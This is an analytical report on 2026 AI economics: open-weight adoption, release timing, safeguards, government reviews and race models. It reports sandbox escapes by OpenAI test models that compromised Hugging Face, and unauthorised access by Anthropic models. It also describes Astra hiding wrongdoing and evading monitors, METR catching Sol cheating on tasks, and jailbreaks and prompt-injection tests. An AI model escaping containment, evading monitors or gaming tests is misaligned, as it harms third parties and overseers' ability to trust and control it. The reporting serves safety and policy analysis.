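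Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses data from company cards and bill payments, and treats payments to platforms that serve many models as a rough sign of open-weight use. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. The share reached 6.4% in Ramp's September report. Of the businesses using these platforms in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding cheap models rather than replacing expensive ones. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that paid for AI. Heavy users have the most to save and are more likely to employ engineers who can set up routing between models.

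By September the large models Opus, Fable and Sol handled 45% of the tokens in Ramp's data, down from a peak of 53% in August. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that these models and GPT-6's Astra accounted for a much larger share of spending, 69.5% in October. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects that kind of work to rely on cheaper and faster models. That expectation fits the cost-per-task calculation, because a wrong answer about a delivery date usually costs less than a bug in a bank's software.

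Ramp's sample includes more than 70,000 American companies, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026). It misses free tools, staff who use personal accounts for work, and companies that aren't Ramp customers. A business that rents chips and runs an open-weight model itself would probably show up as a cloud customer. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, so a few hundred companies in the sample can shift the spending totals.

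Neither dataset gives a good estimate of how strongly developers respond to price. On OpenRouter, models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, and Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is relatively insensitive to price. But that figure compares different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, so it doesn't measure how usage changes when one model gets cheaper or a rival offers the same quality for less. Ramp's reports of cheaper defaults suggest a stronger response, at least for routine work.

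### Building a product on open weights

A developer can also take an open-weight model and train it further. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model this way. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company compared several open models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The company chose Kimi based partly on three tests, which measured factual knowledge about coding, the ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well the model predicted the company's own code.

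Cursor then trained Kimi on more code, and later used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions. It penalised the model for using too many tokens, tool calls and turns, and the penalty rose most steeply for the first few. The resulting model, Composer 2, therefore learned to finish easy requests quickly and still spend time on hard ones.

On a test drawn from Cursor's own engineering work, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for the original Kimi, 58.2% for Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for GPT-5.4. Composer 2's median cost per task was close to that of smaller models, or of large models set to low effort. Cursor designed both the test and the training, which gives its model an advantage. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 66.5% in Cursor's setup and 75.1% in OpenAI's.

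Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 from the same base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked second on time and cost per task in independent tests. Cursor charges $2.50 per million output tokens for the standard version and $15 for the fast one.

Products like this also make open-weight use hard to see in spending data. A company that uses Composer 2 pays Cursor, an American software company, even though the model began in a Chinese lab.

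### Safeguards in the weights and in the service

The cost-per-task formula includes only what the developer pays. If a product helps someone break into a stranger's computer, the developer can ignore that harm unless customers, courts or regulators hold it responsible. Safeguards can even lower a model's benchmark score. In Cursor's comparison on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each as a failure. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants the task done, since a blocked task costs as much as a failed one.

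Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so copies of the weights include the refusals. CAISI calls these refusals model-level safeguards, and it calls measures that the provider runs around the model, such as classifiers, system-level safeguards. A provider can also monitor use, ban customers and fix weaknesses as they appear, but only while the traffic passes through its own service.

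| Who runs the open-weight model | Trained refusals | Screening and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The lab that made it | Present | Whatever the lab provides |
| Another hosting company | Present if it leaves the model unaltered | Whatever the host adds |
| The application developer | Present if it leaves the model unaltered | Whatever the developer adds |
| Someone who removes the refusals | Weak or absent | Probably none |

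Trained refusals offer limited protection because, according to AISI, people with the model's weights can often reverse them easily. Ordinary training for a new purpose may also change how a model responds to harmful requests, so a developer who alters a model should repeat the safety tests.

Several companies can share responsibility for a model, as with Composer 2. Moonshot trained the base model, Cursor altered it, and the hosting company Fireworks AI supplied the platform. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, Moonshot confirmed the arrangement and called it an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison reproduced. Moonshot's filters would not screen requests that Cursor's users send through Fireworks, so Cursor or Fireworks would have to do any screening. None of the three tests that Cursor used to choose its base model measured resistance to misuse.

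### What government testers found

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the most useful for a developer who plans to host a model. The testers ran the downloaded weights on their own cloud servers without adding filters, then compared the model's safeguards with those of American models as ordinary customers receive them, with filters. The results show how much weaker the safeguards are for a developer who self-hosts, but not how much of the difference comes from weaker training and how much from missing filters.

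GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing working attacks on software flaws. CAISI interprets this to mean that the safeguards depend on the request sounding malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

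GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. Developers have a direct reason to care about hijacking because it can harm their own customers, whereas help with a cyberattack mostly harms other people.

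Tests of DeepSeek's models also found weak safeguards. AISI reports that V4 Pro occasionally refused cybersecurity tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the American test of the same model, from April 2026. An earlier CAISI evaluation, in 2025, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on security, performance and even cost, according to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of. AISI's figure of $0.28 per task suggests that the cost finding is out of date, at least for tasks V4 Pro can do reliably.

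The UK and US governments tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the cyberattack tasks testers assigned. On 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in browser software, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

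*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, cites the result of zero out of 41 as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That is fair for Kimi K3, but the margin may not last long. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on its cybersecurity tests in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this lag might not hold after the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If it does, capabilities that closed labs now guard with filters will be available in open-weight models without those filters within months.

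### Why developers still want open weights

Open weights also have advantages that developers can't get from a closed service. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records away from the lab that made the model. A company can adapt the model to its work, as Cursor did, and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. With a closed model, the lab can change or retire the version a product depends on, and the developer has to test the product again.

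Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model without asking permission. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. AISI researchers use open weights for safety research that requires access to a model's internal workings. However, a lab can release weights without saying what data it used in training.

Developers had more reason in 2026 to avoid depending on a single supplier. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. A developer whose product depended on Fable 5 would have had to find another model at once. A developer who used an open-weight model through a hosting company could also lose that host, but could then move the same model to another host or run it on rented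 machines.

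## What laboratories release, hold back and price, and when

A lab that delays a model for more testing may lose part of the short period when no rival can match it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this argument in a June 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes at length. Ball wrote that labs spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and earn back a significant fraction in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball had a stake in the question, since OpenAI had just hired him as its head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

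### What a delay costs

Suppose a model earns a margin of $250 million a week until a rival matches it in week 20, and nothing after that, for a total of $5 billion. If the lab delays release by six weeks for more testing and the rival's date doesn't change, the lab loses $1.5 billion, or 30% of the total. If the rival arrives in week 10 instead, the delay also costs $1.5 billion, but that is 60% of the $2.5 billion the model could have earned.

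If rivals wait too, the window shifts later and the lab loses little. If the window lasts W weeks, the lab delays by d weeks and a rival responds by waiting r weeks, where r is no larger than d, the lab loses a share (d − r)/W of its margin.

| Six weeks of extra testing | Rival due in week 20 | Rival due in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival doesn't wait | $1.5 billion (30%) | $1.5 billion (60%) |
| Rival waits three weeks | $0.75 billion (15%) | $0.75 billion (30%) |
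| Rival waits six weeks | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The last row isn't exactly zero because the money arrives later. At a 20% annual cost of capital, waiting six weeks for $5 billion costs about $100 million. So most of the cost of careful testing comes from being the only lab that does it.

The example overstates the loss because customers keep paying for the lab's older model while they wait. If the older model earns $100 million a week that the new model would have replaced, six weeks of testing cost $900 million rather than $1.5 billion. But a late model may also miss the kind of loyal early users that a few models attracted on OpenRouter, which would add to the loss.

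How long a model goes unmatched depends on which rival is catching up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. Closed rivals can be faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 on July 9. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5. If that counts as a match, Fable 5 went unmatched for 30 days, though it still led several rankings in August.

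### Earlier releases, cheaper siblings and retirements

The best-known case of a lab hurrying a release is OpenAI's o3-mini, though the case is not clear-cut. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive, promised "much better" models and said the company would fast-track some releases. OpenAI made o3-mini generally available on January 31. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1.

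But OpenAI had already said in December that o3-mini could be out by the end of January. The technology site BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* pointed out that on January 17, three days before R1 appeared, Altman wrote that the model was finished and would come out in about two weeks, which meant around January 31. R1 may have kept o3-mini from being delayed, but it can't have moved the release by more than a few days, and outside safety researchers had finished testing the model before R1 came out.

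OpenAI's choice of which model to release may be more informative than the date. It had previewed o3-mini as a cheaper, faster version of o3, its strongest reasoning model, and didn't release o3 itself until April. Releasing a smaller model lets a lab compete with a cheap rival while it is still testing the larger one.

OpenAI has since made this a regular part of its releases. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three tiers, Sol, Terra and Luna, which the company can update on separate schedules. Terra performed about as well as the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, at half the price. A lab that does this undercuts its own product, but if a rival is about to offer the same thing, it might otherwise lose those customers anyway.

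Cheaper models in the same family still need testing. All three GPT-5.6 models got much better at developing attacks on software when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so a customer willing to wait can get more dangerous help from a small model than its tier suggests. OpenAI matched the safeguards to each model's abilities.

Labs also withdraw models that cost too much to serve, even ones that customers like. The money spent on training is gone either way, so the decision depends on how else the lab could use the chips. If a chip earns $3 an hour above its running cost with the old model and $8 with the new one, the lab gives up $5 an hour by keeping the old one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 in 2025 largely for this reason. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for it. Less than two months after releasing it, OpenAI announced that it would switch the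 model off for developers in July and recommended GPT-4.1, which gave similar or better results on many tasks at a much lower price.

Rationing is a milder option. For the first week after Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, most paying subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on the model. After that, they had to buy credits to use it. OpenAI offered a very fast version of Sol on Cerebras chips, but only to selected customers until it had more capacity.

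### Why some labs publish their weights

The leading Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed, mostly because they have more revenue to lose. Z.ai's revenue was still tiny in 2025, so it risked little by letting other companies sell access to its models. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, any cloud company could sell access to the model for less, and Fable's release window would end on the first day.

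Publishing also brings a follower customers it couldn't otherwise reach. An American company that would never send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expects Chinese companies to use open models to spread their technology worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported in July. That month, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). American models had accounted for roughly 70% of the platform's traffic a year earlier, and by August they accounted for about 30% (Fortune, 2026). American limits on chip sales to China probably add to the appeal of publishing, since a lab short of chips can let hosting companies abroad serve its foreign users.

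According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also used to justify staying closed by saying that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. Pastor reports that after R1 came out, Altman conceded that OpenAI might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 the company published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but not those of its flagship. Google similarly releases open Gemma models while keeping its larger Gemini models closed. Both companies can attract developers this way without giving away the models that earn the most.

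Companies that make money whichever model customers choose have more reason to favour openness. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers. Both signed an open letter backing open models in July 2026, while the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese ones.

Ball has extended his release-window argument to open weights. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports his argument that open models speed up adoption but slow progress at the frontier, because they reduce the reward for the next expensive training run. Ball also doubts that the leading Chinese model of that month was as cheap as it looked, since it used so many tokens. If he is right about progress, open weights would give safety researchers more time but leave the leading labs with less money to pay them. There was little sign of a slowdown in 2026,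 when Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year.

### One model with two levels of access

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too risky for the public and offered it only to selected institutions, which used it to find security flaws in important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, eventually included institutions in about 15 countries, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). On June 9, Anthropic released the next version under two names so that it could sell the model widely without giving everyone its dangerous abilities. Anybody could buy Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described Fable as the first model of its class that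 the general public could use.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safeguards use classifiers to check each request and answer for signs of a cyberattack. Fable hands any blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who found a small gap would still be some way from anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made Fable's much larger than any earlier model's.

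In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, a change that it said had real drawbacks for its relationship with customers. Users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. But with the safeguards in place, Anthropic could earn back its training costs from the whole market rather than from a few vetted institutions.

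OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for its Astra model in September. It restricted the cybersecurity abilities of the public version and gave a small group of testers access to the advanced ones. It planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Two-level access works only while the safeguards hold, because the public version contains everything the restricted version does. A lab that publishes its weights can't use this approach, since it gives up control of the safeguards.

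### Keeping a model inside the lab

A lab can also keep its strongest model for its own staff. It gives up sales, but it can use the model to speed up its research, and rivals can't distil the model without access to it. The lab also doesn't have to lower any prices, because the release window hasn't started. But if a competitor releases an equally good model in the meantime, the lab may never earn the margin available early in that window.

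Holding a model back protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't stop the model from causing harm during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left the models connected to the internet. In August, Altman told the Sources newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

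### How OpenAI slowed Astra

The Hugging Face incident led to the most public delay by any lab in 2026. Right after it, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, which delayed some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the incident.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework required it to put stronger safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development and expand testing before any release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models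 because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could study how the models behaved. Many other research jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work given priority. New monitors watched training runs for signs of unauthorised access or sabotage. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the run. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays" in its research but gave no figure.

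OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the critical level. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that, after the extra weeks of safeguard work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Some of the improvement came from changes to Astra's earlier training rather than from the delay.

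OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. It had never published a planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days the slowdown added. At a hypothetical margin of $250 million a week, a 27-day delay would cost nearly $1 billion. The large training run that OpenAI held back longest was for future versions of Astra, so part of the cost will fall on a later release.

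OpenAI released Astra with some problems unresolved. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged the release acceptable anyway, partly because Astra broke fewer rules in ordinary tests, and added monitoring to all public use of Astra that involved tools.

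Days before OpenAI's August 18 post, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, two days before Astra. OpenAI therefore delayed while its closest competitor did not, which is the expensive case in the example.

OpenAI faced other pressures, including from its own staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several people who had led safety work at the company had recently left. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra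 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough, and called for governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

The Astra case is good evidence that a leading lab can delay a release by several weeks in a tight race, but weaker evidence about longer delays. OpenAI still had a recent flagship to sell, and its August discount on Sol may have helped keep customers while Astra was late, though competition from Opus 5 could also explain the discount.

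### Government release reviews

The US government began to influence release dates in June 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing such a model with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order ruled out mandatory licences for releasing models.

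The government intervened in two releases before this system existed.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed export controls | Asked for a limited release |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then some US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A small group of partners |
| Wait for public access | 19 days | 13 days |

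Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a transparent process set out in law. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped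 the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more ordinary coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then it had been on sale for three days out of 22.

If a lab loses $250 million in revenue for each week a model is unavailable, a 19-day suspension would cost it about $680 million. One more week of testing before launch would cost $250 million, so on revenue alone it would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of such a suspension by at least 37 percentage points. This leaves out harm to the public and damage to the lab's reputation. It also holds only if a lab can predict what will alarm officials, and Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government beforehand.

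The release of GPT-5.6 went more smoothly because the government acted before the public had access. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of approved partners. OpenAI agreed and held back the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, along with Sol, though the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that Terra and Luna did not advance the frontier. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI tested the models. Altman said the company made "many changes" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

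People involved disagreed about whether this amounted to approval. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a July report on the launch, a source said the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. In practice, a company that had just seen its main rival lose its best model overnight would find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

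The reviews were also narrow. The government's stated concern was cybersecurity, and a model can pass a cybersecurity review and still behave badly in other ways. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting.

In early August, officials showed companies a framework for future reviews. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report based on people briefed at the White House, said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that officials didn't clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to launch. During a review, the lab has to limit its own employees' access to the model, which could slow research as well as sales. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that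 the government had still not published the framework by mid-October.

Even supporters of government involvement disliked how it began. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy abilities that matter for national security, but criticises the White House for acting without a law or clear thresholds. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, warned in CyberScoop of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Companies can start a known 30-day review earlier, but they can't plan for an order that arrives on a Friday evening.

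### Does delay send users to Chinese models?

The main objection to these reviews is that they slow American labs but not Chinese ones. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on technology, warned in June that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the country's strategy for winning the AI race. He repeated the warning in July, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of web programming ability, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

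The release-window formula supports part of this argument. If every closed lab goes through the same 30-day review, their windows all move together and none loses much to the others. But open-weight models are exempt, so a closed lab whose Chinese open-weight rival is four months behind loses about a quarter of its window unless it can run the review alongside its own testing. This is harder to do if labs are asked to submit models that are almost ready to launch. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers have made a similar point about American companies, since those trying to catch up by releasing open-weight models would face fewer checks than the leaders.

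There is less evidence that customers left because of the 2026 delays. Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of June 8, and the government didn't act against Fable until that Friday evening. By mid-July, with Fable back and GPT-5.6 on general sale, Chinese models accounted for a record 58% of the tokens that American firms used on the platform. Their usage rose before, during and after the delays, so the growth probably had another main cause. Price is the obvious candidate, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50.

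People who lost access to Fable also had better substitutes than the Chinese model V4. V4 performed at roughly the level of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were several months old, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still selling newer models. Someone willing to pay Fable's price for difficult work would probably have tried those newer models first.

The objection is more convincing over longer periods and outside the United States. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that this was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models and models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Z.ai responded by advertising that nobody could withdraw its models. Its shares rose more than 30% on the first trading day after the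 suspension, though it had also just released GLM-5.2. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI instead, so a foreign government that wants a secure supply may leave one American company without choosing a Chinese one.

Ball's essay also raised a problem with limiting releases to approved customers. Companies are building data centres that cost $100 billion on the assumption that they can sell AI services worldwide, and a hundred approved customers couldn't pay for them. A review before a global release delays a lab by a few weeks, but permanently limiting who can buy would remove most of its market.

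Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending reviews to open-weight models. That would remove the advantage held by American labs that publish their weights. It would have little effect on Chinese labs, which could decline a voluntary American review and publish anyway. The August framework also placed no restrictions on open models after their release.

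## What economic models say about rivalry and safety effort

How much a lab loses by delaying a release depends on whether its rivals also wait, so its best choice depends on what it expects them to do. Economists study such situations with game theory, looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, so labs that would all prefer to be careful may still cut back on safety to keep up with each other.

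*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a trade-off that most of the models share. Developers can put resources into performance, which raises their chance of winning, or into safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. Whether rivalry reduces safety depends mostly on what the winner gets and what the developers know about each other.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Team i has a random skill cᵢ between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − sᵢ. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

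The number e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins however careful it is, but a team can overtake almost anyone by being slightly less careful when μ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If a team raises its safety level by a small amount d, it gains d in the 1/n of cases where it wins. But its chance of winning falls by about d/μ, and each lost win costs it e·s. The two effects balance when

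s = μ / (n·e)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. If skill matters twice as much, so that μ is 2, two teams choose full safety.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore overtake if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be safer than that. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), which gives these risks when μ and e are both 1:

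| Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any skill | Disaster risk if everyone knows every skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how far behind they are, because they then know how much safety to give up to get ahead.

Adding a team doesn't always increase risk. If each team knows only its own skill and enmity is low, at 0.1, the winner's average safety level is about 0.61 with two teams and 0.63 with three. An extra team makes it more likely that the winner is very skilled, and skilled teams can be careful and still win.

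A close rival makes this race much riskier. When e is 1, if distillation cuts the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety level also falls from 0.4 to 0.1. But this result depends on the first AI ending the race. A lab whose rival catches up after a month can still sell its current model and compete again with the next one, so it has less reason to sacrifice safety to win with one release.

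### More firms sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the structure of the industry affects the trade-off between speed and safety. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve the firm's chance of building AGI first, while resources put into safety lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delay AGI.

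When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. A simpler contest shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, which is 100 units. If one of two equal firms adds a unit, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.5%. If one of ten equal firms does so, its chance rises from 10% to about 10.9%. The smaller firm gains nearly twice as much because its rivals hold more of the total speed. A single firm would gain nothing because it was already certain to win.

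Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

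In a hypothetical race, four equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, with a 60% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 50. Each firm expects 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 50, or −20. If one firm drops out and the others are just as reckless, that firm expects −30, because it gives up its chance at the prize but still faces the same risk of catastrophe. Each firm therefore stays in, although all four would be better off with no race.

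*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when to invest under uncertainty. It identifies a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. In this model, well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction. A firm can't pay damages after extinction, but the same alignment failures could also cause smaller disasters that it would have to pay for.

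In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. Limiting every lab's chips could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The researchers also find that a firm can sometimes reduce the danger by committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals respond by slowing down too.

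Cheap imitation matters here mainly because it lets more firms enter. In the model, adding firms divides a fixed pool of resources into smaller shares. But real entrants have often brought new money and chips, and the leaders' spending has grown at the same time. The result therefore applies better to breaking up a large lab than to another well-funded lab entering the market.

### Releasing early or waiting to learn

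A public release can reveal problems that testing missed, and rivals can learn from them too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this as a game with two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period if its technology is safe. If the technology is unsafe, the firm pays a liability of L and then withdraws it.

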